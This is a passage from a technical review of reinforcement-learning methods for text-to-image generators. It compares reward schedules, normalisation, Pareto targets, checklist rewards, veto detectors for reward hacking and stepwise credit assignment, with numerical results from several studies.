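After the curriculum, DiT4SR scored well above its starting point on both MUSIQ and MANIQA, so any early damage that these metrics can detect was either small or temporary. But the paper reports no measurements from the points where training switched reward models, and both metrics are poor at detecting local defects.

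Whether a later reward can correct a flaw learned earlier probably depends on the algorithm. If early training has given all the restorations of one photograph the same painterly texture, and a stricter reward lowers every score by 0.2, the penalty cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. GRPO can remove the texture only if some images in the group have less of it than others. ReFL avoids this problem because it follows the reward's gradient for each image separately. Most of the FinPercep-RM experiments used ReFL, so they are an easy test of recovery. DiT4SR still improved with GRPO, but by less than with ReFL.

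It is safest to switch to the detailed reward before hacking starts, but a fixed number of steps would not suit every reward. FLUX.1-dev collapsed at about step 160 when Wang and colleagues trained it on HPSv2 for *Pref-GRPO*, while the HPS run by Hong and colleagues lasted until about step 1,200. It might be better to switch as soon as an independent metric stops improving while the reward keeps rising.

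### Alternating preference, object and text rewards

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, used a schedule for a different purpose, which was to make one generator do well on several rewards that need different prompts. A prompt for testing object counts, for example, usually doesn't call for written text.

DiffusionNFT is also the name of their training algorithm, which avoids computing the probability of each denoising step. It takes finished images, adds noise to them as in ordinary training, and converts each image's reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the group average. In its simplest setting, the loss is

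$$r\,\|v_\theta - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|(2v_{\text{old}} - v_\theta) - v\|^2,$$

where $v$ is the true velocity for the noisy image, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the network that generated it, and $v_\theta$ is the prediction of the network in training. Suppose, in one dimension, that the old prediction was 0.5 and the true velocity is 0.7. An image with $r=1$ pulls the new prediction towards 0.7, one with $r=0$ pushes it the other way, towards 0.3, and an average image leaves it at 0.5.

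The recipe for several rewards has five stages:

| Stage | Rewards | Iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 | 800 |
| 2 | The same three, plus the GenEval object detector | 300 |
| 3 | PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 | 200 |
| 4 | The same three, plus the GenEval object detector | 200 |
| 5 | The same three, plus text accuracy | 100 |

The preference stage comes first because Zheng and colleagues chose an unusual starting point, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance. This standard technique strengthens the prompt's effect by comparing predictions made with and without the prompt. Without guidance, the model's images are poor before reinforcement learning, and its GenEval score is only 0.24.

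| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | −0.58 | 5.13 |
| Untrained, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 | 5.36 |
| After five stages, without guidance | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 1.49 | 6.01 |

These results show that a later training stage doesn't have to erase the gains from an earlier one. The final 100 iterations did not use the object detector, yet the model finished with a GenEval score of 0.94. A DiffusionNFT run on the GenEval reward alone reached 0.98 but scored only 0.36 on text. ImageReward and the aesthetic score also rose, although neither was a training reward. But both are learned models of what people like, so they may share the weaknesses of PickScore and HPSv2.1.

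In a separate run on the text reward alone, the score approached its maximum within 100 iterations, but training was unstable. Zheng and colleagues stabilized it by slowing how quickly the network that generates the training images follows the network being trained. They also used a weaker version of this slowdown in the fifth stage, so the schedule did not provide all of the stability. They tested several parts of the algorithm separately but never compared the five stages with a single stage that used all the rewards.

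### The recipe on a stronger generator

The recipe did badly when a different team, mostly from Arena, tried it. Arena runs a public leaderboard where people vote between images from different models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the recipe to FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, and compared the trained model with the untrained one on 1,000 prompts from real users.

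Gemini 3.5 Flash judged every pair of images twice, with the order reversed the second time. The trained model's win rate was 0.290 (95% confidence interval 0.266 to 0.315), where 0.5 would mean a tie. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the win rate was higher, at 0.396, but still favored the untrained model. No human raters judged this comparison.

The rerun had five stages of 30 steps each. Ban and colleagues tested the model after each stage and reported the best result, so the win rate was no higher than 0.290 at the end of any stage. The first stage used only PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, so the object and text rewards and the switching between rewards cannot have caused this early damage.

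The later stages did not repair it either. They all kept the three original rewards and added only an object detector or a text reader. If the first stage had made the images garish, for example, neither addition would have penalized that. A later stage can correct early hacking only if its reward penalizes the damage.

The rerun by Ban and colleagues differs from the original in that it put the text reward in the fourth stage, ended with preference rewards, and ran for 150 steps, about a tenth of the original training. The difference in starting models probably matters more. Stable Diffusion without guidance could improve a lot with almost any sensible reward, whereas FLUX.2-dev already made good images. This fits the results of Hong and colleagues, whose larger generator also had less to gain from training on HPS.

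The same algorithm did much better, reaching a win rate of 0.642, when Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on preference and rubric rewards together, with no stages. Those runs changed the rewards as well as the schedule, so they do not show that stages are harmful. Ban and colleagues also used a single random seed for every result.

### Ordering the prompts

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *POCA*, keep the same rewards throughout training and change the prompts. They want the model to put specified text into an image without degrading it. Their three rewards measure text accuracy, match with the prompt (CLIP) and visual appeal (HPS-v2.1). They report that under ordinary GRPO, 50 of 100 training samples gave conflicting signals.

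Their curriculum divides 300 training steps into three equal stages. Before each stage, the current generator makes several images for every prompt, and the prompts are ranked by difficulty using the images' average text accuracy, so the ranking adapts to what the generator has learned. The easiest 30% of prompts make up 60% of the training prompts in the first stage, 40% in the second and 10% in the third. The hardest 30% make up 10% in each of the first two stages and 30% in the third. Another team could copy the switching rule exactly.

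POCA also filters the images in each group by *Pareto dominance*. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Consider four images:

| Image | Text | CLIP | HPS | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.27 | Good example |
| B | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.28 | Good example |
| C | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.26 | Ignored |
| D | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.25 | Bad example |

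No image dominates A or B, so both count as good examples. D dominates nothing, so it counts as a bad one. C is worse than A but better than D on every reward, so POCA sets C's advantage to zero.

The filter does not remove every conflict. An image with perfect text but the worst CLIP and HPS scores in its group would meet both definitions, because no image dominates it and it dominates none. The algorithm still computes the image's advantage from all the rewards, so the balance between them determines whether training reinforces it.

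The results on English prompts show the effects of the filter and the curriculum separately. Sentence accuracy is the share of text lines that the generator renders without mistakes.

| Training of the AnyText generator | Sentence accuracy | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 0.883 | 0.262 |
| GRPO on an equal sum of rewards | 72.5% | 0.897 | 0.271 |
| Pareto filter, no curriculum | 73.8% | 0.900 | 0.270 |
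| Filter and curriculum, one stage | 75.7% | 0.897 | 0.269 |
| Filter and curriculum, three stages | 76.5% | 0.899 | 0.269 |

Choosing prompts by difficulty raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points even with one stage, and three stages added only 0.8 points. The curriculum slightly lowered the CLIP and HPS scores, which is unsurprising because it ranks prompts only by text accuracy.

Fan and colleagues also report steadier progress with the Pareto filter, while the CLIP score of the ordinary GRPO run went up and down between steps 40 and 280. This is evidence that conflicting rewards can make training erratic, even when none of them locates defects. In a study with 22 participants and 50 sets of images, people preferred POCA to both the untrained generator and ordinary GRPO on text accuracy, fit with the prompt and appearance.

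### What a fixed mixture cannot do

A developer can get some of the apparent advantages of a schedule without one by mixing prompts for different rewards in the same batch. A reward that is too hard at first may do no harm in a mixture. If no image in a group contains legible text, the text reward is zero for all of them and does not affect the comparison, so the other rewards guide training until the generator starts to produce letters. Introducing the detailed reward later helps more when it is noisy, as FinPercep-RM may be, because the noise would otherwise disturb the updates from the first step.

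A schedule can also stop using an exploitable reward once it has served its purpose. Suppose a trick raises an overall score by 0.10 and lowers a detailed score by 0.06. An equal mixture of the two gives the trick a net reward of 0.02, however long training lasts, while a final stage on the detailed reward alone penalizes it by 0.06. Of the three schedules, only the FinPercep-RM curriculum replaces its first reward this way, though the anchor loss and the CLIP-IQA encoder carry some of the old score into the new one. DiffusionNFT keeps its preference rewards to the end, which may be why the later stages could not fix FLUX.2-dev.

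None of these papers compares a schedule with a fixed mixture of the same rewards. A proper test would start every run from the same generator, train it for the same number of steps, and repeat it with several random seeds. One run would go from the simple reward to the detailed one, another would use both throughout, and a third would reverse the order. A fourth would use only the detailed reward with a lower learning rate, since smaller updates might stop the oscillation without a schedule. People would then need to mark local defects in images from each run, at the step where the reward switches and at the end.

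## How can an overall preference score be combined with specific checks?

A fixed mixture of rewards needs no schedule, but it needs a rule for combining the scores. The obvious rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a number and adds the results. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, the images stayed oversaturated because HPS still dominated the reward.

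A reward can dominate a sum because it varies more than the others. *Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text in a requested colour. The rewards were text accuracy, a colour check by a vision-language model, and PickScore divided by 26. All three fell between 0 and 1, but PickScore varied little. Training on their equally weighted sum raised text accuracy from 0.65 to 0.94, but raised the rescaled PickScore only from 0.855 to 0.869.

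A sum also lets a gain on one reward offset a loss on another, and the same can happen within a single preference score. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on their preference score alone, the images stayed visually appealing but followed the prompt less and less.

Finally, some checks do not suit every prompt. A penalty for unrequested objects makes sense for a logo with no background, but Ban and colleagues point out that adding some flowers or a woman to a country road in an Impressionist style is a legitimate creative choice.

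### Giving each reward its own scale

Lyu and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each reward and only then combine them. With $M$ rewards, the advantage of image $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\frac{R_{m,i} - \mu_m}{\sigma_m},$$

where $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $m$ within the group. This example uses two rewards with equal weights:

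| Image | Text accuracy | PickScore ÷ 26 | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.86 | −1.41 | −0.89 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.87 | −0.41 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0 |

The sum favours D, which has the best text and the lowest PickScore. With separate scales, training favours C, which does well on both.

Multi-GRPO raised PickScore to 23.31, compared with 22.59 for the plain sum of the rewards and 22.24 before training. Text accuracy was slightly lower than with the sum (0.938 against 0.943) and colour accuracy was slightly higher. Multi-GRPO also changes how the generator samples images, but that change alone improved PickScore only modestly, so the separate scales probably account for most of the gain. All three measures were training rewards, so these results show a better balance between the rewards but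 do not establish that there was less reward hacking.

Leaving out the factor $1/M$ tripled every advantage and improved all three scores further, with PickScore reaching about 23.8. Lyu and colleagues keep the factor because they expect it to help when there are many rewards.

Scaling each reward separately also brings back the illusory advantage for each one. If four images differ in PickScore only because of errors in the reward model, those errors count as much as real differences in text accuracy. In the plain sum, they would hardly matter.

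### Pairing an object detector with a preference score

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* handles scale differently, by training a *critic* with a separate output for each reward. The critic is a network that predicts the final reward from a noisy, half-finished image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing the separate outputs with a single shared one lowered the GenEval score from 0.499 to 0.424 and the HPS score from 0.344 to 0.314.

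The study pairs GenEval with HPS because they tend to fail in opposite ways. Training with GenEval alone produced bare backgrounds, while adding HPS produced richer scenes that still contained the requested objects. The evidence for this is sample images. According to the paper, the pairing only delays hacking, and the shortcuts can return if training runs long enough, so it recommends stopping early.

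Combining rewards also slowed progress on each of them. The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 300 iterations:

| Training | CLIP | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, each reward alone | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.976 |
| Critic, all three rewards | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.924 |
| GRPO, all three rewards | 0.280 | 0.339 | 0.771 |

The critic did much better than GRPO on GenEval but worse on HPS. The paper adds the three scores, which gives 1.514 for the critic and 1.393 for GRPO. This sum has the same problem of scale, because GenEval varies far more than the other two scores.

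DDPO failed to converge on the mixture, but it had also diverged on GenEval alone, so there is no reason to attribute the instability to the combination.

### Targets in place of weights

Even when the rewards are on the same scale, someone has to choose their weights. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the weighted sum with a separate target for each prompt. They argue that the highest achievable score differs between prompts, so pushing every prompt towards the same goal encourages hacking.

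A weighted sum of rewards keeps rewarding higher scores after a prompt has run out of real improvements, while a target gives training a point at which to stop. The paper writes the usual loss as a constant minus the weighted rewards and attributes the problem to the constant being the same everywhere. The constant cannot itself be the cause, because it has no effect on the gradient.

Their method works as follows:

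1. The original generator makes 50 images for each prompt, and several reward models score them.
2. The images that no other image dominates form the prompt's *Pareto frontier*. Each represents a different trade-off between the rewards.
3. During training, the method matches new images to points on the frontier. It uses *optimal transport*, which looks for the matching with the smallest total cost, where cost is the squared distance between the two sets of scores.
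4. Gradients through the reward models then move the new images towards their targets.

Suppose two new images score (0.3, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3) on two rewards, and the frontier contains (0.6, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.6). Matching each image to its nearer target gives a total squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, while the opposite matching gives 0.74. The matching with the smaller total lets each image improve most on the reward where it already scores higher, so training does not push all images towards the same trade-off between the two rewards.

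Ba and colleagues also removed unreliable rewards. They started with four reward models, whose accuracy at predicting human preferences ranged from 60% for CLIP to 88% for a model called HP. GPT-4o checked the generator's images at intervals for early signs of collapse, and it agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. When it found such signs, the method dropped the reward responsible and returned to an earlier checkpoint. Training then continued on the two strongest rewards, HP and ICT, with the best images from the current batch as new targets.

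Ba and colleagues measure joint progress by counting how often a new image beats the original generator's image on every reward. For HP and ICT, this happened 48% of the time. Training on HP alone reached 36%, and the weighted sums reached 26% to 30%. If each reward had an independent 50% chance of improving, the figure would be 25%, so the weighted sums did little better than chance by this measure.

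Removing the optimal transport step lowered the figure to 18%, and skipping the final phase with new targets lowered it to 39%. But the full method reduced the CLIP score for more than half of the images.

Ten people also compared the results on prompts from real users. They preferred the new method to the original generator 76% of the time, to a weighted sum of all four rewards 80% of the time, and to training on HP alone 61% of the time. The weighted sum did worse against the new method than HP alone did, which suggests that adding weak rewards to a strong one can make results worse. The study reports using 300 prompts, but all seven published win rates correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 93, so the comparisons may rest on fewer judgements than the description implies.

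### Turning requirements into a checklist

Normalisation and Pareto targets take the rewards as given. A rubric reward changes what they measure, by asking explicit questions about each image.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, write a new checklist for every prompt. They ask OpenAI's o4-mini several times for criteria covering matters such as object counts, positions, written text and realism. They shuffle the order of these topics each time, because a fixed order could bias the answers. The model then picks the ten most important criteria from the pool. During training it looks at each image and gives every criterion a 1 or a 0, and the reward is the average:

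$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} y_i.$$

An image that meets eight of its ten criteria scores 0.8. A developer can see which two it failed, information that a preference score doesn't provide. But a mangled hand lowers the score by only 0.1 if one criterion covers it, and not at all if none does.

Feng and colleagues trained two generators that produce images as sequences of tokens. These are their GenEval scores:

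| Reward | Phi3, 3.8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.762 | 0.524 |
| CLIPScore | 0.809 | 0.567 |
| HPSv2 | 0.804 | 0.556 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.800 | 0.573 |
| X-Omni's mixture of rewards | 0.808 | 0.557 |
| RubricRL | 0.847 | 0.601 |

RubricRL had the best overall score on both generators. The larger generator's counting score rose from 0.456 to 0.613, but the smaller one's did not improve. GenEval measures the kind of requirement that a checklist states directly, so these results are good evidence that checklists help generators follow prompts. They provide little evidence about artifacts or repetitive styles.

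A checklist's questions may also not reflect what people care about. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vision-language model with ordinary instructions can be up to 10% worse than a trained preference model at predicting human choices. It therefore learns a fixed set of rules from human preferences and uses them for every prompt.

One method begins with 256 pairs of images and a record of which image people preferred in each pair. A vision-language model explains each preference and turns these explanations into general rules. It then scores every image against every rule, using the probability it assigns to the answer "yes". The final reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities.

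The weights come from logistic regression, which looks for the weighted rules that best predict the human choices:

$$\min_{w}\ \lambda\sum_j |w_j| + \sum_i \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-z_i \textstyle\sum_j w_j \Delta_{ij}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference between the two images of pair $i$ under rule $j$, and $z_i$ is 1 if people preferred the first image and −1 if they preferred the second. The first term penalises every weight, which pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero. The second term is large when the rules rank the less preferred image higher. The procedure then takes the pairs that the current rules still rank incorrectly, asks the vision-language model what the rules have missed, and repeats the cycle with the new suggestions.

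Kao and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person the prompt didn't mention, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. A generator trained on the learned rules kept to the requested objects and their arrangement. Kao and colleagues also report better results than with single-score rewards on two prompt-following benchmarks, TIIF and UniGenBench++.

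A fixed rule set is easier to inspect and needs no new questions for each prompt, but the separate questions in RubricRL can be more specific. For example, a general rule that all requested objects should be present gives one answer for the whole prompt, so it may not show which of ten objects is missing.

### Checks that use no learned model

Every checklist still relies on a vision-language model to answer its questions, and a generator can learn to exploit that model's mistakes. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training on scenes simple enough for ordinary code to check. A typical prompt asks for three red circles to the left of two blue squares on a plain background.

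To create each task, a program places coloured shapes at random, lists everything that is true of the scene, and writes a prompt from some of these facts. This guarantees that at least one image can satisfy the prompt. To score a generated image, the program separates it by colour, finds connected regions, classifies each as a circle, square or triangle, then counts the shapes and measures their sizes and positions.

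The training reward gives partial credit. If a prompt requires the circles to be at least 40 pixels to the left of the squares and they are only 30 pixels away, that requirement scores 0.75. The reward multiplies the weighted sum of these scores by a penalty factor, so that the generator can't score well by meeting only the easy requirements.

Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on easy tasks of this kind. The share of test scenes it drew without any errors rose from 2.8% to 28.3%, and some of the skill carried over to ordinary prompts. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.616 to 0.729, mostly because it got the positions and counts of objects right more often. On 160 ordinary prompts, human annotators preferred the trained model's images to the original's 71.6% of the time.

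However, the checks affected style. The aesthetic score and HPSv2.1 fell slightly, and in one sample the trained model drew a vase as a flat shape with no shading. Exact code can verify a requirement without error, but it doesn't assess how the rest of the picture looks.

Li and colleagues combine this reward with others by mixing prompts instead of adding scores. The geometry program scores images for prompts about shapes, and GenEval2's own judge scores images for prompts from GenEval2, the successor to GenEval. GRPO subtracts each prompt's mean score, so it never compares scores in different units. The difference in units can still affect the size of the updates if the code divides by the spread of the whole batch.

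Adding the shape tasks to GenEval2 training improved all ten of the other metrics that Li and colleagues report. People preferred the resulting images to those from training on GenEval2 alone 58.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 52.6% to 64.6%). When Li and colleagues added the tasks to a mixture of five rewards, eight of the ten metrics improved, but text accuracy fell from 0.856 to 0.826. They attribute this to the smaller share of prompts left for the original rewards.

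### The Arena recipe

The October 2026 study by Ban and colleagues combines a preference model, checklists and separate scales. Its method selects the checks that apply to each prompt and uses some of them only to cancel undeserved rewards.

The preference model learned from about 5 million votes that people cast on the Arena leaderboard between April 2025 and June 2026, comparing images from more than 100 generators. It gives each image a score $s$ and follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer image A to image B is

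$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

An image that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. While training the preference model, Ban and colleagues slightly changed the images' brightness, contrast and colours and added noise to make the scores less sensitive to such details.

A *faithfulness checklist* checks whether the image shows what the prompt asks for. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 18 yes-or-no questions for each of 10,000 training prompts, and an open vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, answers them during training. Some questions depend on others, so if a picture that should contain moons has none, the question about whether they are in the right place also counts as failed. The reward is the share of questions answered "yes".

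A *constraint checklist* covers what should be absent, with questions such as whether the background is plain. Ban and colleagues added it because the faithfulness checklist can encourage clutter. One prompt described children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid wooden horse on the table, presumably because that made the toys easier to recognise.

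A *gate* restricts the constraint checklist reward to strict prompts, which leave little room for additions. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 3,140 prompts as strict, 4,443 as neutral and 2,405 as open, such as "Cat in red moccasins". Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with Gemini 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

The combined reward is

$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{constr}},$$

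where each $z$ is a reward after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over the whole batch. The gate $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. In the first stage, $\bar z_{\text{pref}}$ is simply the normalised preference score.

#### A veto on rewards for hacking

After the first stage, Ban and colleagues examined 205 cases in which the trained model had failed and found two recurring hacks. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photographs even when the prompt specified a different style, such as a storybook illustration.

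They then trained a second model with a reward that included a detector for each hack. The text detector checks one image. The style detector compares the new image with one from the original generator and picks the more photographic one, because one image isn't enough to tell how far the style has drifted. A gate turns the style detector off for prompts that ask for a photograph.

When a detector fires, it cancels any positive preference reward:

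$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(0,\, z_{\text{pref}}).$$

Here $v$ is 1 if any applicable detector fires and 0 otherwise. An image earns nothing for passing the detectors.

The alternative is to treat a clean result as one more reward in the sum. Suppose 80% of the images in a batch are free of garbled text. After normalisation, a clean image would earn 0.5 for this and an image with garbled text would lose 2. The following example leaves out the constraint reward:

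| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Total with veto | Total with added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, garbled text | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Fairly attractive, clean | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Dull, clean | −0.8 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Dull, garbled text | −0.8 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −3.1 |

Both methods rank the fairly attractive, clean image first. But with the added reward, the dull, clean image beats the attractive one with garbled text, although the dull image is worse on both preference and faithfulness. The generator could therefore raise its reward by making plain images that contain nothing resembling text. The veto removes the benefit of the hack without creating this incentive.

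The added penalty would also grow as the hack became rarer. If only 1% of images had garbled text, each would lose almost 10 points before any clipping, so a few mistaken detections could disturb the update. The veto can never remove more than the image's own preference reward. But as the last two rows show, this means garbled text does not lower a dull image's reward.

#### Averaging two models

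The first and second models had similar overall results but made different mistakes. On 1,000 validation prompts, the first clearly lost to the original generator on 204 and the second on 234, with only 92 in common. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the weights that training had added to each model. Averaging needs no further training and produces a single model that takes the usual amount of compute to run.

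### What the combination achieved

Ban and colleagues repeated the experiments with PickScore instead of their own preference model, and used two AI judges. The following table gives win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev on the validation prompts, where 0.5 is a tie.

| Reward | Arena preference, Gemini judge | Arena preference, GPT-5.4 judge | PickScore, Gemini judge | PickScore, GPT-5.4 judge |
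|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| With constraints on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.556 | 0.520 | 0.499 |
| With constraints on strict prompts (first model) | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| With detectors as a veto (second model) | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
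| With detectors as an added reward | 0.526 | 0.473 | 0.419 | 0.411 |
| Average of first and second models | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.623 |

The clearest result is that training with the preference score and the faithfulness checklist together improved on the original generator, which held for both preference models and both judges. Training with the preference score alone left the generator about as good as before, and training with the checklist alone made it clearly worse by washing out detail and dropping requested styles.

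The effect of adding constraints for strict prompts is harder to assess. With the Arena preference model, the constraints raised the win rate from 0.589 to 0.642 when Gemini was the judge, but made almost no difference when GPT-5.4 was. With PickScore, the gain was large under GPT-5.4 and almost zero under Gemini. The study's text reports Gemini gains of 7.1 percentage points with Arena and 4.9 with PickScore, but its table shows only 5.3 and 0.4.

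The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, which went from 0.642 to 0.635. They may still have reduced garbled text and photographic drift, which affect only some prompts and so may have little effect on the overall rate. Clean text accounted for 9% of the second model's wins, compared with 3% for the first. But Ban and colleagues do not report how often each hack occurred with and without the detectors, which would have been a more direct test.

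How the detectors entered the reward mattered much more. The veto scored 0.635, against 0.526 for the added reward. The gap was even wider with PickScore, where the added reward left the generator worse than before training. Adding a check for defects to the sum may still work, since realism rose when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward. ArtifactReward gives graded scores, whereas these detectors output only yes or no.

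The averaged model had the best win rate in every column. With the Arena preference model, its win rate was 0.660, compared with 0.644 for an average of two checkpoints from the same run, a gap small enough that much of it could be chance. With PickScore the gap was larger, at 0.626 compared with 0.561, which supports the claim that the improvement came from combining two different rewards.

#### How far to trust the numbers

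Ban and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so their confidence intervals, such as 0.617 to 0.666 for the first model, account only for variation from the choice of prompts. Scores from a second training run might differ by more than the gaps between the best three models.

They also tested five checkpoints from each run and reported the best one's win rate on the same prompts used to choose it, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. If all five were equally good and their errors unrelated, picking the best would add about 1.5 percentage points to the win rate. That is too little to explain the jump from 0.507 to 0.642, but it is twice the gap between the first and second models.

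Ban and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by running the checkpoints they had already chosen on 791 prompts from another benchmark. The averaged model still scored highest, at 0.601. The first and second models tied at 0.563, barely above the 0.556 for preference and faithfulness without constraints. Ban and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller because these prompts are simpler.

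In blind human votes on the Arena leaderboard, the rating rose from 1132.8 for the original FLUX.2-dev to 1190.3 for the first model and 1202.1 for the averaged one. The averaged model's 69-point lead over the original means that people would prefer it in about 60% of direct comparisons. The margins of error are 14 points for the original and 13 for the averaged model, so the overall improvement is well supported, but the 12-point gain from averaging is not.

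This is stronger evidence than most studies in this field offer, but it is not independent. Most of the researchers work for Arena, whose votes also trained the preference model and whose users supplied the training prompts. The recipe may therefore suit Arena's voters in particular, and people who use images for other purposes could have different preferences. Ban and colleagues plan to release 1,000 of the training prompts so others can repeat the work with PickScore. Their own run on this smaller set reached 0.615 after averaging.

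They also tried the first stage on Ideogram 4, a generator known for rendering text, and added a text-accuracy reward because training had damaged that skill. Even with this added reward, the Arena preference model alone produced a win rate of only 0.266. Adding faithfulness raised it to 0.401, and adding constraints for strict prompts raised it to 0.553. On the leaderboard, the trained model scored 19.5 points higher than the original, though its own rating had a margin of error of 13 points. A 19.5-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons.

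## Does a separate reward for each denoising step help?

The Arena recipe changes what the reward measures, but training still gives the same credit to every denoising step, from the early ones that settle the layout to the late ones that refine details.

Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, explain this order with a short calculation. Broad shapes are much stronger than fine detail in natural images, while the added noise is equally strong at every scale. The ratio of signal to noise at time $t$ is

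$$\text{SNR}_t(k) = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2 \frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}},$$

where a higher $k$ means finer detail and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $\alpha = 2$, a pattern with $k = 1$ becomes as strong as the noise at $t = 0.5$, halfway through generation. A pattern nine times as fine gets there only at $t = 0.1$.

Giving every denoising step equal credit for the final image's score can reinforce mistakes. If an early step gives a car the wrong colour and later steps correct it, a high final score reinforces the early step too. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows two images that lost reward at the same step but still finished with high scores, so equal credit would reinforce that step in both.

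These errors tend to cancel over many images, because a step that has no effect on the score gets positive credit about as often as negative credit. Giving every step equal credit therefore makes learning slow and noisy, but it still raises the final reward on average.

### How DenseGRPO scores a step

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, reward each step for how much it improves the picture. Reward models expect finished images, so the method first has to complete the unfinished ones:

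1. The generator makes an image with the usual random sampler and saves the noisy version $x_t$ at every step.
2. A deterministic sampler completes a picture from each saved version, adding no further randomness.
3. The reward model scores every completed picture. The score for the picture completed from $x_t$ is $R_t$.
4. The step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ earns the gain $\Delta R_t = R_{t-1} - R_t$.
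5. GRPO compares this gain with the gains of the other images in the group at the same step.

Here is an example with four steps:

| Step | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.66 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.70 | +0.04 |

The gains add up to 0.20, the overall change from 0.50 to 0.70. The total always equals the overall change because each intermediate score is added in one step's gain and subtracted in the next. The generator therefore can't raise its total by making the intermediate pictures score well.

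If the group's average final score were 0.60, ordinary GRPO would reinforce all four steps, including the second. DenseGRPO would reinforce the second step only if its gain of −0.04 was higher than the other images' average gain at that step.

### Better credit for the same reward

Suppose $R_t$ were exactly the average final score of all the images the random sampler could still make from $x_t$. The gain would then measure how much the step changed the expected final score. Apart from the effects of normalisation, training on gains would optimise the same objective as training on the final score, with less noise.

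Giving each denoising step its own reward doesn't correct errors in the reward model, because it only divides up the score that the reward model gives. If the reward model overrates vivid colours, DenseGRPO can find the steps that add them and reinforce those steps more reliably. A defect map, by contrast, can lower the score of a damaged image.

The results fit this argument. Deng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards and compared DenseGRPO with Flow-GRPO. The first column of results comes from test prompts for the training task, and the other columns come from DrawBench.

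| Training reward | Reward, Flow-GRPO → DenseGRPO | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 → 0.97 | 4.01 → 3.83 | 1.03 → 1.02 | 3.18 → 3.03 |
| Text accuracy | 0.92 → 0.95 | 4.06 → 4.02 | 0.95 → 0.91 | 3.17 → 3.12 |
| PickScore | 23.31 → 24.64 | 4.22 → 4.06 | 1.28 → 1.41 | 3.38 → 3.39 |

DenseGRPO achieved a higher training reward but a lower DeQA score in every run. ImageReward rose clearly only in the PickScore run, where the training reward, like ImageReward, was a model of human preferences.

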